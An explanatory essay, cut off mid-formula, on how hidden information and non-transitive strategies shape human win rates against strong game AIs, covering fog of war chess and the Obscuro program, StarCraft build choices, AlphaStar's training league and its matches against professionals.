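Players can guess wrong about each other even in a game with no random draws. In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal the coins at the same time. Even wins if the coins match, and Odd wins if they differ.

As in rock paper scissors, a predictable plan gives the secret away, so Even has to randomise. If Even shows heads with probability p and Odd shows heads with probability q, Even wins with probability

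pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 1/2 this comes to 1/2, whatever q is. The lecture *Game Theory (Part 15)* describes the general aim as maximising the minimum of your expected payoff. This guarantees only an average payoff, not a win in any single game. Odd will still guess right half the time without any skill, and Even can't play better against a good opponent.

### Chess in the fog

Fog of war chess requires the same kind of guessing, but about far more. Jens Bæk Nielsen and Torben Osted invented it in 1989, according to *Fog of War Chess* (Stannat, 2026). The pieces start and move as in ordinary chess, but each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can legally move to, including any enemy piece they could capture there. If an unseen piece blocks a pawn, the player learns that the square is occupied but not which piece is on it. Nobody announces an attack on the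 king, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king. A player who has only losing moves left must make one of them. The game has no random events, so players can be surprised only by their opponent's choices.

With only the two kings left, ordinary chess is a draw, but here the position can turn into matching pennies. (Squares have a letter from a to h, counting from White's left, and a number from 1 to 8, counting from White's end.) Suppose Black's king is in the corner on a8, White's is on c6, both players know this, and it is White's turn. White can go to b6 or c7, and Black can't see either square. Black's only safe reply is b8 if White went to b6, and a7 if White went to c7. Black has to guess, so White wins at once half the time. Zhang and Sandholm show that White can do slightly better than half overall, because White keeps some winning chances even after Black guesses right.

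With a full set of pieces there are many more such guesses. If you always played the same way and your opponent knew how, they could work out where all your pieces were. They would in effect be playing ordinary chess, while you still couldn't see all of their pieces. Zhang and Sandholm point out that randomising matters more here than in some poker situations, where the deal already keeps each player's cards secret. In some small poker endgames, a player can do nearly as well as possible without randomising.

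Hidden information also makes bluffing possible. In one game the program Obscuro played against itself, White captured on d6 with a bishop, where Black could recapture it. But Black couldn't see whether White's queen was on d1, protecting the bishop, and risked losing its own queen by recapturing. A good player has to mix protected captures with bluffs, because Black would learn never to recapture if White made such captures only with the queen in place, and would learn to recapture every time if White always bluffed.

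### How Obscuro chooses a move

Before each move, Obscuro lists every position that fits what it has seen so far. At five seconds a move, the list has about 17,000 positions on average, though it can exceed a million. Analysing them all would take too long, so the program picks up to a few hundred at random and combines them with whatever is still relevant from its previous calculations. From these it builds a tree of possible continuations. A player's strategy has to be the same in any two positions the player can't tell apart.

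The program then looks for an approximate equilibrium of this smaller game. It gives each side a provisional strategy and adjusts both over many rounds, shifting probability towards moves that would have done better against the other side's play so far. Meanwhile, it extends the tree along promising lines, and Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, scores the new positions as if both players could see the whole board.

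When time runs out, Obscuro has a probability for each possible move and draws one at random from at most the three most probable. If it doesn't classify its strategy as safe, it plays the most probable move. In a 1,000-game match, the normal program scored 70% against a version without these limits. Small probabilities often come from unfinished calculations, so a player who acts on them is often choosing among bad moves at random.

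One part of the calculation is too large to do in full. My best move depends on what you think I know, which depends on what you think I think you know, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm give an example in which nine steps of this reasoning connect two quite different positions, each reached after two moves by each player. Following every chain could mean considering more than 10^18 positions, so Obscuro ignores the more remote ones. This usually works well, but the resulting strategy is not an exact equilibrium, even for the part of the game that the program examines.

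Obscuro won 97 games and lost 3 against chess.com players rated from 1450 to 2006. The researchers excluded another 17 games for reasons such as lost connections and opponents who were clearly losing on purpose. Obscuro also beat the top-ranked player, rated 2318, by 16–4 in a match that took two days, so the human had a night to study the first ten games. Two equal players would produce a score at least this one-sided in only about 1.2% of such matches. All games against humans allowed three minutes per player plus two seconds a move.

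The two results are consistent with the Elo formula, by which a program that scores 80% against a player rated 2318 should score between 96% and 99.8% against players rated from 1450 to 2006. The human win rate fell from 20% to 3% as the humans got weaker. If coin flips had decided a fifth of all games, even the weaker players would have won at least 10%. Hidden information therefore does not give everyone the same chance, because it takes skill in fog of war chess to reach a position where a lucky guess wins.

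Zhang and Sandholm report that most of the 20 games were decided when one side lost material to something it couldn't see. They argue that such losses don't necessarily result from bad play, because strong players have to take calculated risks. Obscuro also benefited from hidden information. In one game that it was losing, it left its own king undefended and sent its queen around the edge of the board to attack the human's king. The attack worked, though the human could easily have stopped it if the queen had been visible.

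### Losing in two moves

Obscuro can also lose almost immediately. White opens by moving a pawn to c4. Black moves a pawn to d5, which opens the diagonal from a4 to Black's king on e8. White's queen then moves to a4, attacking the king. Black can't see the queen, and if Black advances the pawn to d4, White captures the king. In chess notation, the moves before the capture are 1.c4 d5 2.Qa4+ d4.

It may seem that a perfect player would always guard the king in case the queen was there. But guarding takes a move, and if White has done something else, Black has wasted it. Suppose White's expected score is as follows (the numbers are invented):

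| | Black guards the king | Black does something else |
|---|---|---|
| **White attacks with the queen** | 50% | 100% |
| **White makes a quiet move** | 60% | 50% |

In equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing plans, White attacks one time in six and Black leaves the king unguarded one time in six. White then scores 58.3%. In one game in 36, White attacks an unguarded king and Black loses at once. Black could prevent these losses by always guarding, but White would then always make the quiet move and score 60%, so a perfect Black player accepts them.

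This also gives weak players a chance. In the model, a beginner who knew only this queen move and always played it would win at least one game in six against a perfect Black player.

In the real game the trick works much less often. Zhang and Sandholm had Obscuro play itself 10,000 times, and as Black it answered White's first move with the pawn to d5 in 0.9% of games. Black can't see any of White's possible first moves, so the figure should be the same when White starts with c4. Someone who tried the trick in every game would therefore win this way less than 1% of the time. It succeeded in exactly this form once in the 10,000 games. Nine other games also ended within six moves because a player hadn't guarded against a queen on that diagonal or the matching one on the other side.

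Zhang and Sandholm think that most or all of these ten short games are probably part of optimal play. That is plausible for most of them, but less so for the shortest. They show that after 1.c4 d5 White can gain nearly a pawn on average by mixing the queen attack with a quiet knight move, because Black can't defend both the king and the pawn on d5. A perfect player might therefore never move the pawn to d5 so early, and a loss in that line would then result from a flaw in Obscuro's play.

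As a check, the researchers also had Obscuro play an opponent that moved at random, and Obscuro won all 1,000 games. They note that even an exact equilibrium player should have some chance of losing to a random one. In one losing sequence, the random player starts with c4 (one time in 20), finds the queen move (one time in 23), and captures the king (about one time in 30). Obscuro must also have moved its pawn to d5, which it does 0.9% of the time. Even if Obscuro never guarded its king afterwards, this sequence would occur only about once in 1.5 million games. There are other ways to lose, but we should still expect 1,000 straight wins.

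### When some losses are unavoidable

Given enough games, a random player will play every possible sequence of moves, so a strategy that never lost to a random player would never lose to anyone. There must therefore be a minimum human win rate above zero unless the stronger player has a strategy that is certain not to lose. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, both sides have such a strategy. In fog of war chess, probably neither side has one, though the game is far too large to check.

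A player can sometimes force a win despite hidden information. Stannat studied endings in which one player has only a king left and the other knows where it starts but not where it moves after that. A king and queen can always force a win, and so can a king and two rooks. The pieces advance together and protect each other, leaving the lone king fewer and fewer squares to hide on. A king and one rook can force a win in ordinary chess but not always here, because the player with the lone king may guess right every time. These proofs ignore the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Stannat suspects that the queen method takes longer than that. A strong enough advantage can therefore remove luck from the rest of the game, and part of playing well is reaching such positions.

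Even where no plan is certain to win, the chance of failure may be negligible. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, describe a game in which one player secretly picks one of two options and the other tries to guess it. A right guess wins, and after a wrong one they play another round. No guessing plan is certain to succeed, because the hider could pick the other option every time. But a player who guesses at random fails n times in a row with probability

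(1/2)^n,

which is 25% after two rounds and about one in a million after 20. If the rounds can go on for ever, the guesser wins with probability 1. Stannat's proof about the single rook likewise shows only that the lone king can escape, not how often it would.

The minimum therefore depends on how many lucky guesses the weaker player needs and how many chances the stronger player gets to recover. In the ending with two kings, one wrong guess loses the game, but a player who is far behind may need a dozen right guesses in a row. The claim that "a human can always win" could mean that a human wins one game in five or one in a million.

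A perfect program's score also depends on the human it plays. If the two take turns with the white pieces and the human also plays perfectly, each will average 50%, which is the value of the game. Anything the program scores above that comes from the human's mistakes.

### Playing safe and exploiting mistakes

Another of Obscuro's games against itself shows how a player who is behind can force an even chance of winning. White was slightly down in an endgame and gave up a rook on e6, where Black's king captured it. White's bishop could then attack the king from either c4 or h3. If White knows where everything is and chooses between the two squares at random, White wins immediately half the time, however well Black plays. If the attack fails, White is three points of material behind, roughly the value of a knight or a bishop.

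If White would score r after a failed sacrifice, the expected score from trying it is

1/2 + r/2.

Against a perfect opponent, White might expect 40% by playing on quietly and 10% after a failed sacrifice. The sacrifice is then worth 55%, so it is the better choice. Against a weak opponent, these figures might be 90% and 50%. The sacrifice is then worth 75%, so White should avoid it.

Obscuro is designed to play close to equilibrium whoever its opponent is, so it would make the same sacrifice against a weak player as against a strong one and give the weak player some unnecessary wins. Zhang and Sandholm chose this deliberately and acknowledge that a program designed to exploit weak players might do better against them. Some of the three losses to lower-rated players may have resulted from that choice.

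A player who tries to exploit an opponent's mistakes can be exploited in turn. Suppose Odd shows heads in 60% of games of matching pennies. Even wins 50% of games by tossing a fair coin but 60% by always showing heads. If Odd notices and switches to tails, Even loses every game. Showing heads three quarters of the time is a compromise that wins 55% if Odd doesn't change but only 25% if Odd switches to tails. Tossing a fair coin is the equilibrium strategy, and the only one Odd can't exploit. *StratFormer* (2026) describes the same trade-off in games such as poker.

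In more complicated games, a player can sometimes take advantage of mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average, which researchers call safe exploitation. The player risks only what the opponent's earlier mistakes have already given away. This normally requires an exact equilibrium, which nobody has for large games. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, therefore replace the value of the game in that guarantee with the worst result the player's approximate strategy could suffer. The new guarantee is weaker but still useful.

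*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a poker program that was trained against many kinds of weak opponents and could use what it had seen in earlier hands. It won more from weak players, including kinds it had not met in training, and did no worse against equilibrium opponents. But an equilibrium opponent doesn't look for weaknesses, so the second result is not strong evidence that the program is safe against someone who does.

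Equilibrium play therefore does not minimize the win rate of any particular group of human players. An AI that had studied ordinary players could probably beat them more often, at least until they noticed how it was playing.

### What 16–4 says about the game

The best human won four of 20 games (20%) against Obscuro but might score only about 1% against the best engine in ordinary chess. Hidden information may not explain the whole difference, even though the two games use nearly the same pieces and neither contains chance. The match was so short that the human's true win rate could easily be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The gap in skill between the human and the AI may also be very different in the two games.

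Some of the conditions favoured the program. Three minutes is very little time for a human, and the rook-odds games against Leela showed that people can gain a lot from slower play. Fog of war chess is also a young game. It had about 19,000 active players on chess.com in April 2025, and probably few of them had studied it the way professionals study chess. Better-trained humans with more time might have won more than four games.

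However, Obscuro is probably far from perfect. It ran on an ordinary desktop computer, and more thinking time was still making it stronger. With 16 seconds a move, it scored 52.3% against itself with eight seconds, a gain of about 16 Elo points. *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021) describes an earlier program by Zhang and Sandholm, which lost 9–1 to Luis Chan, the top-ranked player at the time. The best human's win rate fell from 90% against that program to 20% against Obscuro, under the same rules.

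One program may already be stronger than Obscuro. *Field-Time Transformers* (Fan and Farina, 2026) describes a neural network that was trained by playing itself and chooses each move without any search. It scored 59.6% over 500 games (276 wins, 44 draws and 180 losses) against a copy of Obscuro's search, with about as many positions in the copy's tree as the original has at five seconds a move. Fan and Farina wrote the copy themselves because the original code is not public. In games against itself, the copy drew more often than the original and had to track far more possible positions, so the two may not be equally strong.

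If it is, the new program leads Obscuro by about 68 Elo points. Adding these to Obscuro's 241-point lead over the top human gives 309, which would lower the human's expected score from 20% to about 14%. This is only a rough guess, because rating leads often don't add up. For example, Zhang and Sandholm put their 2021 program at about 2000, and Obscuro scored 85% against it, which would put Obscuro at about 2300. But Obscuro's match against the top human puts it at about 2560.

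Even this stronger program lost 36% of its games to the copy of Obscuro. Obscuro also drew only 16% of its 10,000 games against itself, a much smaller share than equally rated chess engines draw. So the best human would probably still win some games against a much better program, but no match so far shows whether they would win 10% or 1%.

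## How build choices and counter-builds decide games

StarCraft players also have to guess. Their biggest guess is which build to choose, because how the two builds match up can give one side a large advantage before the armies meet.

### Rushes, safe builds and greedy builds

Opening builds fall roughly into three kinds. A rush is an all-out early attack. Players call a build greedy when it favours workers and new bases, because this leaves them almost undefended for a while. A safe build grows the economy more slowly because it also includes enough defence to survive a rush.

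Rush, greedy and safe builds each tend to beat one of the others and lose to the third. A rush reaches the greedy player before they have enough soldiers to stop it. The same attack fails against a safe build and leaves the rusher with fewer workers than the defender. But if no attack comes, the safe player has wasted money on defences, and the greedy player soon has a higher income and then a larger army. This resembles rock paper scissors, except that the right choice brings an advantage rather than a certain win.

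Counter-builds depend largely on timing. According to Liquipedia's *Build order*, the ideal counter-build combines better-suited units with an attack when the defender is weakest, often just after the defender has spent resources on a new base or technology.

Players call a game a build-order win when the pairing of builds largely decides it. The professional StarCraft II player QXC, in *On Preparation and Build Orders*, gives the example of a Terran who builds a second command centre, the Terran main building, before any building that can produce soldiers. This works very well against a Protoss who is also expanding, but very badly against one who has secretly built a gateway, which produces soldiers, near the Terran's base. The Terran has to choose before seeing what the Protoss is doing, so many games are decided before the players have found each other.

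Flash, a Terran professional, won the final of the OSL, a major Korean Brood War league, by anticipating how his Protoss opponent, Stork, would prepare. Flash had reached the final by taking extra bases early and winning long games, so Stork expected more of the same and prepared greedy builds. Rage explains in *Mind Games* that Flash had worked out weeks earlier what Stork would conclude from watching those games, and won all three games of the final with a carefully timed early attack. Rage therefore doesn't put the wins down to luck alone. The plan was still a gamble, since Stork could have reasoned one step further and prepared for the attack.

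The choice of build matters more in some race match-ups than in others. Liquipedia's *Zerg Strategy* calls the whole Zerg-versus-Zerg match-up rock paper scissors, played with openings that differ mainly in how soon the player can produce the first soldiers. *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (2018) describes a Brood War program with 25 ready-made builds whose win rates against one another are also non-transitive. The program therefore has to change builds when the opponent's build counters its current one.

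### A model with three builds

A small model shows how much a good build choice can help a much weaker player. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them for any AI.

Between equal players, let the counter-build win 70% of games, and let two builds of the same kind win 50% each. Now give the AI an execution advantage, through faster and more accurate control, that wins it 90% of games when both sides choose the same kind of build. The model combines the two effects by multiplying odds, which is the same as adding Elo leads. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, and a 70% chance means odds of 7 to 3. When the AI has the counter-build, its odds are

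9 × 7/3 = 21,

or a 95.5% chance of winning. When the human has the counter-build, the AI's odds are 9 × 3/7 = 3.86, or 79.4%. The AI's chances in all nine pairings are:

| | Human rushes | Human plays safe | Human plays greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI rushes** | 90% | 79.4% | 95.5% |
| **AI plays safe** | 95.5% | 90% | 79.4% |
| **AI plays greedy** | 79.4% | 95.5% | 90% |

No build is better overall than the others, so in equilibrium both sides choose each one a third of the time. The human wins 4.5% of games when the AI's build counters theirs, 10% when both choose the same build and 20.6% when their build counters the AI's. The average of these is 11.7%, which is the human's win rate against an AI that chooses each build equally often, whatever the human chooses.

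A human wins 20.6% of games if they can always predict the AI's build, and 4.5% if the AI can always predict theirs. Most real predictions are less certain. If the AI chooses one build half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, a human who always counters its most common build wins 13.9%.

Stronger counter-builds make prediction much more valuable. If the counter-build wins 90% of games between equals, the AI's odds in the three cases become 81:1, 9:1 and 1:1. The human wins 20.4% of games on average and 50% after guessing the AI's build correctly. An AI that always opened the same way would win only half its games against a human who noticed, although it wins 90% when the builds are alike.

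A larger execution advantage reduces all these figures. With an Elo lead of about 800 points, roughly that of the best chess engines over the best humans, the AI would win 99% of games between builds of the same kind. The human's average win rate would fall to 1.2% with the weaker counter-builds and 3.1% with the stronger ones. In this model, counter-builds raise the human's win rate, but it can still approach zero as the AI's advantage grows.

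That result depends on the decision to multiply odds, which assumes that better execution helps by the same factor in every pairing. It may help much less in the worst ones. If a rush beat a greedy build half the time however well the defender played, and both sides still mixed equally, this pairing would come up in one game in nine and give the human at least

1/9 × 1/2 = 5.6%

of all games. The truth probably lies between the two assumptions and varies with the pairing. Perfect control might save a nearly undefended base from six attackers, but hardly from thirty. QXC does say that some pairings of builds simply lose, but only of players whose skill is fairly even.

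### What scouting can and cannot fix

The AI need not choose blindly for the whole game. It can scout, find out that it has the wrong build and change it.

A worker sent to scout stops collecting minerals and may die. To add this to the model with the stronger counter-builds, suppose scouting reduces the AI's odds by a tenth in every pairing. Suppose also that in half the games where the human has the counter-build, the AI finds out early enough to return the game to the odds for builds of the same kind. The human's average win rate then falls from 20.4% to 14.7%. If the AI always finds out too late, the human's average rises to 21.7%. With the weaker counter-builds, successful scouting only reduces the human's average from 11.7% to 10.9%, so even a small reduction in the AI's odds cancels much of the benefit.

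The opponent will also try to prevent scouting. Rage describes a Brood War game in which the Protoss player Bisu used a famous build that could adapt to almost anything, as long as Bisu could see what the opponent was doing. The Zerg player July opened with fast, cheap soldiers to stop Bisu's early scouts. Bisu suspected an attack and added some defences, but couldn't tell how large it would be. By the time Bisu's first flying scout set out, a dozen stronger Zerg units were already destroying those defences. They then destroyed the building producing Bisu's first invisible soldier, about a second before the soldier was ready.

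Players can also let a scout see something misleading. Rage describes an old trick in which a Zerg player shows the opponent the building for one kind of ground unit, then attacks with flying units. QXC once misread a real clue in a game against a player called RuFF. QXC expected an all-out attack, noticed that RuFF's base lacked some technology, and took this as confirmation. RuFF had instead spent the money on a hidden third base.

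A player who correctly identifies an opponent's build still needs time to respond. Ontañón and colleagues estimate that a change of strategy in Brood War takes about three minutes, compared with about 30 seconds for a change of tactics. An AI might identify the build better than people do and give new orders sooner, but its buildings take just as long to finish. Early rushes are therefore the hardest to answer. QXC notes that a Terran has far more ways to respond eight minutes into the game than after two or three, though a bad pairing of builds can still cause trouble ten minutes in.

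In QXC's example of a later problem, a Terran with three bases faces an attack by two kinds of Zerg ground unit at about nine minutes. If the Terran scouts the preparations, one or two tanks and a few bunkers are enough to stop it. But the Zerg may see the tanks, cancel the attack and build up to 70 workers instead. If the Terran keeps waiting for the attack, the Zerg gets far ahead. If the Terran attacks at once, the Zerg may have too few soldiers. So even after scouting the preparations, the Terran must guess whether the Zerg will go through with the attack. Ontañón and colleagues write more generally that scouting reduces uncertainty about what the opponent has, but a player can only guess the opponent's future decisions from a model of how that opponent plays.

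### Playing safe

A player can also choose builds that have no very bad pairings. The three-build model hides this option because all its counter-builds are equally strong. In practice a rush can end the game against a greedy build, while a greedy build gains only a modest lead over a safe one. The following win rates between equal players, again invented, show the difference:

| | Against a rush | Against a safe build | Against a greedy build |
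|---|---|---|---|
| **Rush** | 50% | 30% | 90% |
| **Safe build** | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| **Greedy build** | 10% | 60% | 50% |

Against an opponent who plays each build equally often, the safe build wins 53% of games and the rush wins 57%. But the safe build still wins 40% in its worst pairing, compared with 30% for the rush and 10% for the greedy build. The safe player accepts a slightly lower average win rate to avoid sudden losses.

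This trade suits the stronger player. With the same 9-to-1 execution advantage, an AI that always plays safe limits the human to at most a 14.3% chance of winning, even if the human expects this and plays greedily. If the AI played safe, rush and greedy builds equally often, a human who rushed every game would win 21.5% of the time. The AI's best mix is about 70% safe builds, 17% rushes and 13% greedy builds, which limits the human to an 11.4% chance whatever builds they choose. If the human also uses their best mix, a human rush meets a greedy AI build in only about one game in a hundred.

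Brood War professionals once had a rule much like this. According to Rage, it said that the better player should play safe and the weaker player should do something unexpected, because the better player's advantage grows as the game goes on. In his best years, the Terran player iloveoov took an early second base in every game and adjusted the details to his opponent's play. Rage says the rule stopped working when the gap between top players narrowed. Safe players had become predictable, so an opponent could spend weeks practising against a single build while the safe player had to prepare for all of them.

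An AI far stronger than any human would be in iloveoov's position rather than that of the later professionals. It could be somewhat predictable and still win, as long as the build it repeated had no strong counter.

### Cycles among whole strategies

Styles of play for the whole game can also be non-transitive, with one beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first. In *Rock, Paper, StarCraft*, Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues (2021) treated programs from a 2015 Brood War tournament as strategies that a player could choose among. They found that an equilibrium mix of the programs was hard to exploit, but that a player could do better against opponents who chose badly by departing from it.

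Human professionals seem to form cycles as well. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) fitted two models to match results among 1,958 professional StarCraft II players. The first gives each player a single strength, as Elo does, and the second allows cycles. On held-out matches, the first model picked the winner 71.3% of the time and the second 76.6%. In men's professional tennis, allowing cycles lowered accuracy slightly, from 65.8% to 65.2%. Lee and Chen suggest that tennis professionals have to be well rounded because opponents soon find any weakness, while StarCraft offers a wider choice of units and strategies.

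They also estimate that 70% of groups of three StarCraft players violate a single ranking, but this is less impressive than it sounds. A group counts if one player does better against the stronger of the other two than against the weaker. This needn't involve a full cycle, and random win rates would produce it in 75% of groups. Fewer than 2% of the pairs had ever played each other, so most of the win rates behind the estimate are themselves guesses. The better predictions are stronger evidence of cycles, though some of the improvement may still come from players getting better or worse over the years, because the model ignores dates.

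### How AlphaStar's league dealt with cycles

Cycles are a serious problem for an AI that learns only by playing its latest self. It may learn to rush, then to defend against rushes, then to play greedily because nobody rushes any more, and then to rush again. Each version can beat the one before it without the AI getting better overall.

DeepMind designed AlphaStar's training to avoid this, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. Several versions then trained against one another in a league, which also kept fixed copies of earlier versions as opponents.

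The versions that DeepMind meant to use against humans were the main agents, one for each race. A main agent played 35% of its games against current main agents. Another 50% were against all the saved players in the league, chosen mostly from those it found hard to beat. If x is the agent's chance of beating a saved player, that player's weight in the draw was

(1 − x)^p,

where p is a positive number that sets how strongly the draw favours difficult opponents. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. Without this weighting, an agent could ignore a rare but deadly counter-build, because a few losses to it would barely change its average. The remaining 15% of games were against old main agents that it could no longer beat and against successful opponents of a special kind, the main exploiters.

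A main exploiter trained only against the main agents and their earlier copies, to find their weaknesses. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, DeepMind saved a copy for the main agents to practise against and sent the exploiter back to the imitation stage to look for a new weakness. League exploiters trained against everyone in the league and looked for strategies that no saved player could handle. DeepMind sent them back to the imitation stage only a quarter of the times it saved a copy.

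The full league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. In 44 days it produced almost 900 saved players.

Recorded human games also helped AlphaStar cover more builds. Trial and error alone would rarely discover a build that needs thousands of correct orders before it gives an advantage. So in some training games, the researchers gave the main agents an extra reward for following a build from a human game, defined as the first 20 units and buildings the player made. A penalty for straying too far from human play kept other human strategies in use.

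In smaller experiments with one race and one map, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1824. Another experiment showed that a rating can almost completely miss a weakness against older versions. An agent trained only against current agents was rated 1519, almost the same as the 1540 of one that also trained against older ones. But against the past version each found hardest, the first won 46% of games on average and the second about 70%.

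Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three saved players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Part of the difference arises because far more groups of three include an exploiter. But if a quarter of the saved players were main agents, cycles would still be more than 200 times as common in groups with an exploiter as in groups without one.

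So the league seems to have produced main agents that improved steadily instead of cycling through the same strategies. They also got better against 17 test opponents from outside the league that specialised in particular strategies, such as early attacks with defensive cannons. But the league could only prepare them for strategies found by its exploiters, which all started from imitations of human play and had only weeks to search. The researchers later tested AlphaStar against people on the public ladder using anonymous accounts, but they say this test didn't directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

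### Do cycles shrink near the top?

A very strong AI would be less vulnerable to counter-builds if there were fewer cycles at higher levels of skill. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that most games people enjoy have this property. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents general strength and width represents the amount of non-transitivity at that height. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everyone. The middle is wide because many styles beat and lose to one another. Near the top, few styles remain and skill decides most results.

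Measuring the width starts with a table of how each strategy does against every other. The strategies in the equilibrium mix for that table form the first cluster. Removing them and repeating the process with the rest gives the later clusters. The width at each level is the number of strategies in its cluster.

If a professional and an amateur each play the three builds from the earlier model, the professional's versions form the first cluster and the amateur's form the second, with three strategies in each. If players at every level had the same three builds and differed only in execution, StarCraft would look like a cylinder. It looks like a top only if good players find that some of the builds no longer work.

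Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle of the spinning top must be extremely wide in many games. In their proof, each player opens with harmless moves that encode which strategy they are using. Both players then look up in a shared table which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. The table can assign wins in any pattern, including a cycle with as many strategies as there are codes. Go allows a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, and ten minutes of StarCraft allows a far longer one. But nobody trying to win would play like this, so the proof doesn't show how wide the top is among strong players.

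The evidence for a narrow top comes from nine games. Eight are small board games with perfect information, such as Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each, the researchers generated up to 2,000 strategies by running standard search programs at different strengths, including some that tried to lose. The clusters were largest at medium strength and small at the top.

That is what we should expect of games with perfect information, where a single pure strategy can be optimal. With hidden information, the best play may require mixing several strategies that beat one another. Two of the games that didn't fit the pattern, Blotto and Kuhn poker, have hidden information. In Blotto, each player secretly divides units among several fields and tries to have more than the opponent on as many as possible. Its clusters kept growing as strategies got stronger. Kuhn poker, which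 uses only three cards, behaved similarly. Czarnecki and colleagues reply that theorists invented such games to study them and not for fun. But StarCraft also has hidden choices, and they are probably what matters most here.

StarCraft II, the ninth game, did show the shape, but all its data came from AlphaStar's league, and the researchers warn that they may have measured the league rather than the game. The earliest agents seem to be trying to lose because later agents had trained to beat them, while they had never trained to defend themselves. The narrow top may have a similar cause. The newest agents had trained against all the earlier ones, but few exploiters had had time to train against them. A longer search might have found more strategies that beat the newest agents.

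Another problem is that the method treats each agent as a pure strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues defend this by arguing that such networks become almost deterministic as training goes on, and they leave mixed strategies to future work. In StarCraft, a strong player may need to mix builds, so the shape of the spinning top for pure strategies is a poor guide to how well the best mixture would do.

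Later studies have found the same shape in human games. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used more than a billion online chess games and found the most cycles among players rated 1300 to 1700, with fewer above and below. But they treated each narrow range of ratings as one strategy, which averaged out differences in style within a range. Where the data had no games between two ranges, they used the Elo formula's prediction. The formula can't produce cycles, so this may make the highest and lowest ratings, where data is sparse, look less cyclic than they are. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in over 10,000 games of Chinese chess, another game with perfect information.

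*The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024) shows theoretically that cycles become small relative to differences in general strength as competitors become more alike. Roughly, when players differ only slightly, each difference helps or hurts by about the same amount against everyone, which puts the players in a single order. This would apply to StarCraft if the best players converged on nearly the same way of playing, but not if they kept choosing between a rush and an extra base, because that difference isn't small.

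The ring attack on KataGo shows that a cycle in full-sized Go can include one of the strongest players in the world. This is consistent with the spinning top if KataGo is still far from perfect play and the narrow part begins above its level, which may well be true. In that case, an AI can be far stronger than every human and still be in the wide part.

Even if the hypothesis were exactly true of StarCraft, we could not use it to work out how often humans win. Czarnecki and colleagues count one strategy as beating another if its average result is better than even. By this definition, every AI build beats every human build in the first version of the three-build model. The AI's builds form one cluster and the human's form a lower one, as the hypothesis allows, yet the human wins 11.7% of games. The human's win rate depends on how large the AI's execution advantage is compared with the advantage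 of a counter-build. A counter-build that wins 90% of games between equal players is worth about 380 Elo points, so an AI with a smaller lead than that would lose more often than it won when a human guessed its build correctly.

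## How StarCraft AI has fared against top players

Most of what we know about how strong AI performs against StarCraft professionals comes from AlphaStar, which played nearly all the games of this kind in 2018 and 2019.

### Eleven games against two professionals

AlphaStar first played a professional in private on 12 December 2018, beating Dario "TLO" Wünsch in all five games. A week later, after more training, it won five more against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, whom DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) places among the ten strongest Protoss players of the time. DeepMind announced both results on 24 January 2019 and showed a live game against MaNa the same day, which MaNa won. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) puts the professionals' record at one win in 11 games.

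The human win rate across the 11 games was 9%, but those games amount to three small tests. All were Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and TLO normally plays Zerg. According to Synced (2019), he practised about a hundred games as Protoss beforehand and rated his Protoss play "not pro level". Only MaNa's six games tested AlphaStar against a professional playing his own race, and the sixth was against a different kind of agent.

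MaNa also faced a different agent in each game. DeepMind had worked out which mix of agents from its training league was hardest to exploit, and it drew each opponent from that mix. This hid AlphaStar's build, as a mixed strategy should, and whatever MaNa learned about one agent's habits might not apply to the next.

The agent in the live game had to move a camera around the map, while the earlier ones could see everything outside the fog at once. It had trained for only seven days instead of 14. MaNa flew a transport carrying a few strong ground units to the edge of AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar turned its much larger army around to deal with them, but the transport picked them up and left. MaNa repeated this several times and AlphaStar kept responding the same way, which gave MaNa time to build an army that could win. Korzekwa calls this a blatant failure to manage units sensibly.

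Korzekwa suggests three possible causes. The agent may have struggled with the camera, it may have needed more training, or AlphaStar may have had flaws all along and MaNa only found one in the sixth game. He mainly suspects the first two, partly because this agent seemed worse than the others at handling events on opposite sides of the map.

DeepMind found that an agent with the camera was almost as strong as one without it, which suggests that the camera mattered less. But this comparison used an internal leaderboard, where a weakness does not lower an agent's rating if the other agents never exploit it. Either way, the loss does not look like an unlucky guess, because a player who guesses wrong about the first transport can still respond differently to the second.

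### Ninety games on the public ladder

In the summer of 2019 DeepMind moved the test to the European ladder, where players could opt in to games that might be against AlphaStar. The three final agents, one for each race, played 30 games each under anonymous accounts, against opponents chosen by Blizzard's matchmaking system. They won 61 of the 90 games, and humans won the other 29 (32%).

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Games won by AlphaStar | Games won by humans | Expected win rate for a human with TLO's rating |
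|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 17% | 54% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 40% | 69% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 40% | 81% |

The last column is a calculation. Blizzard's rating works like Elo but on a different scale. In the version that Vinyals and colleagues used, a player's probability of winning is

Φ(rating difference / 568),

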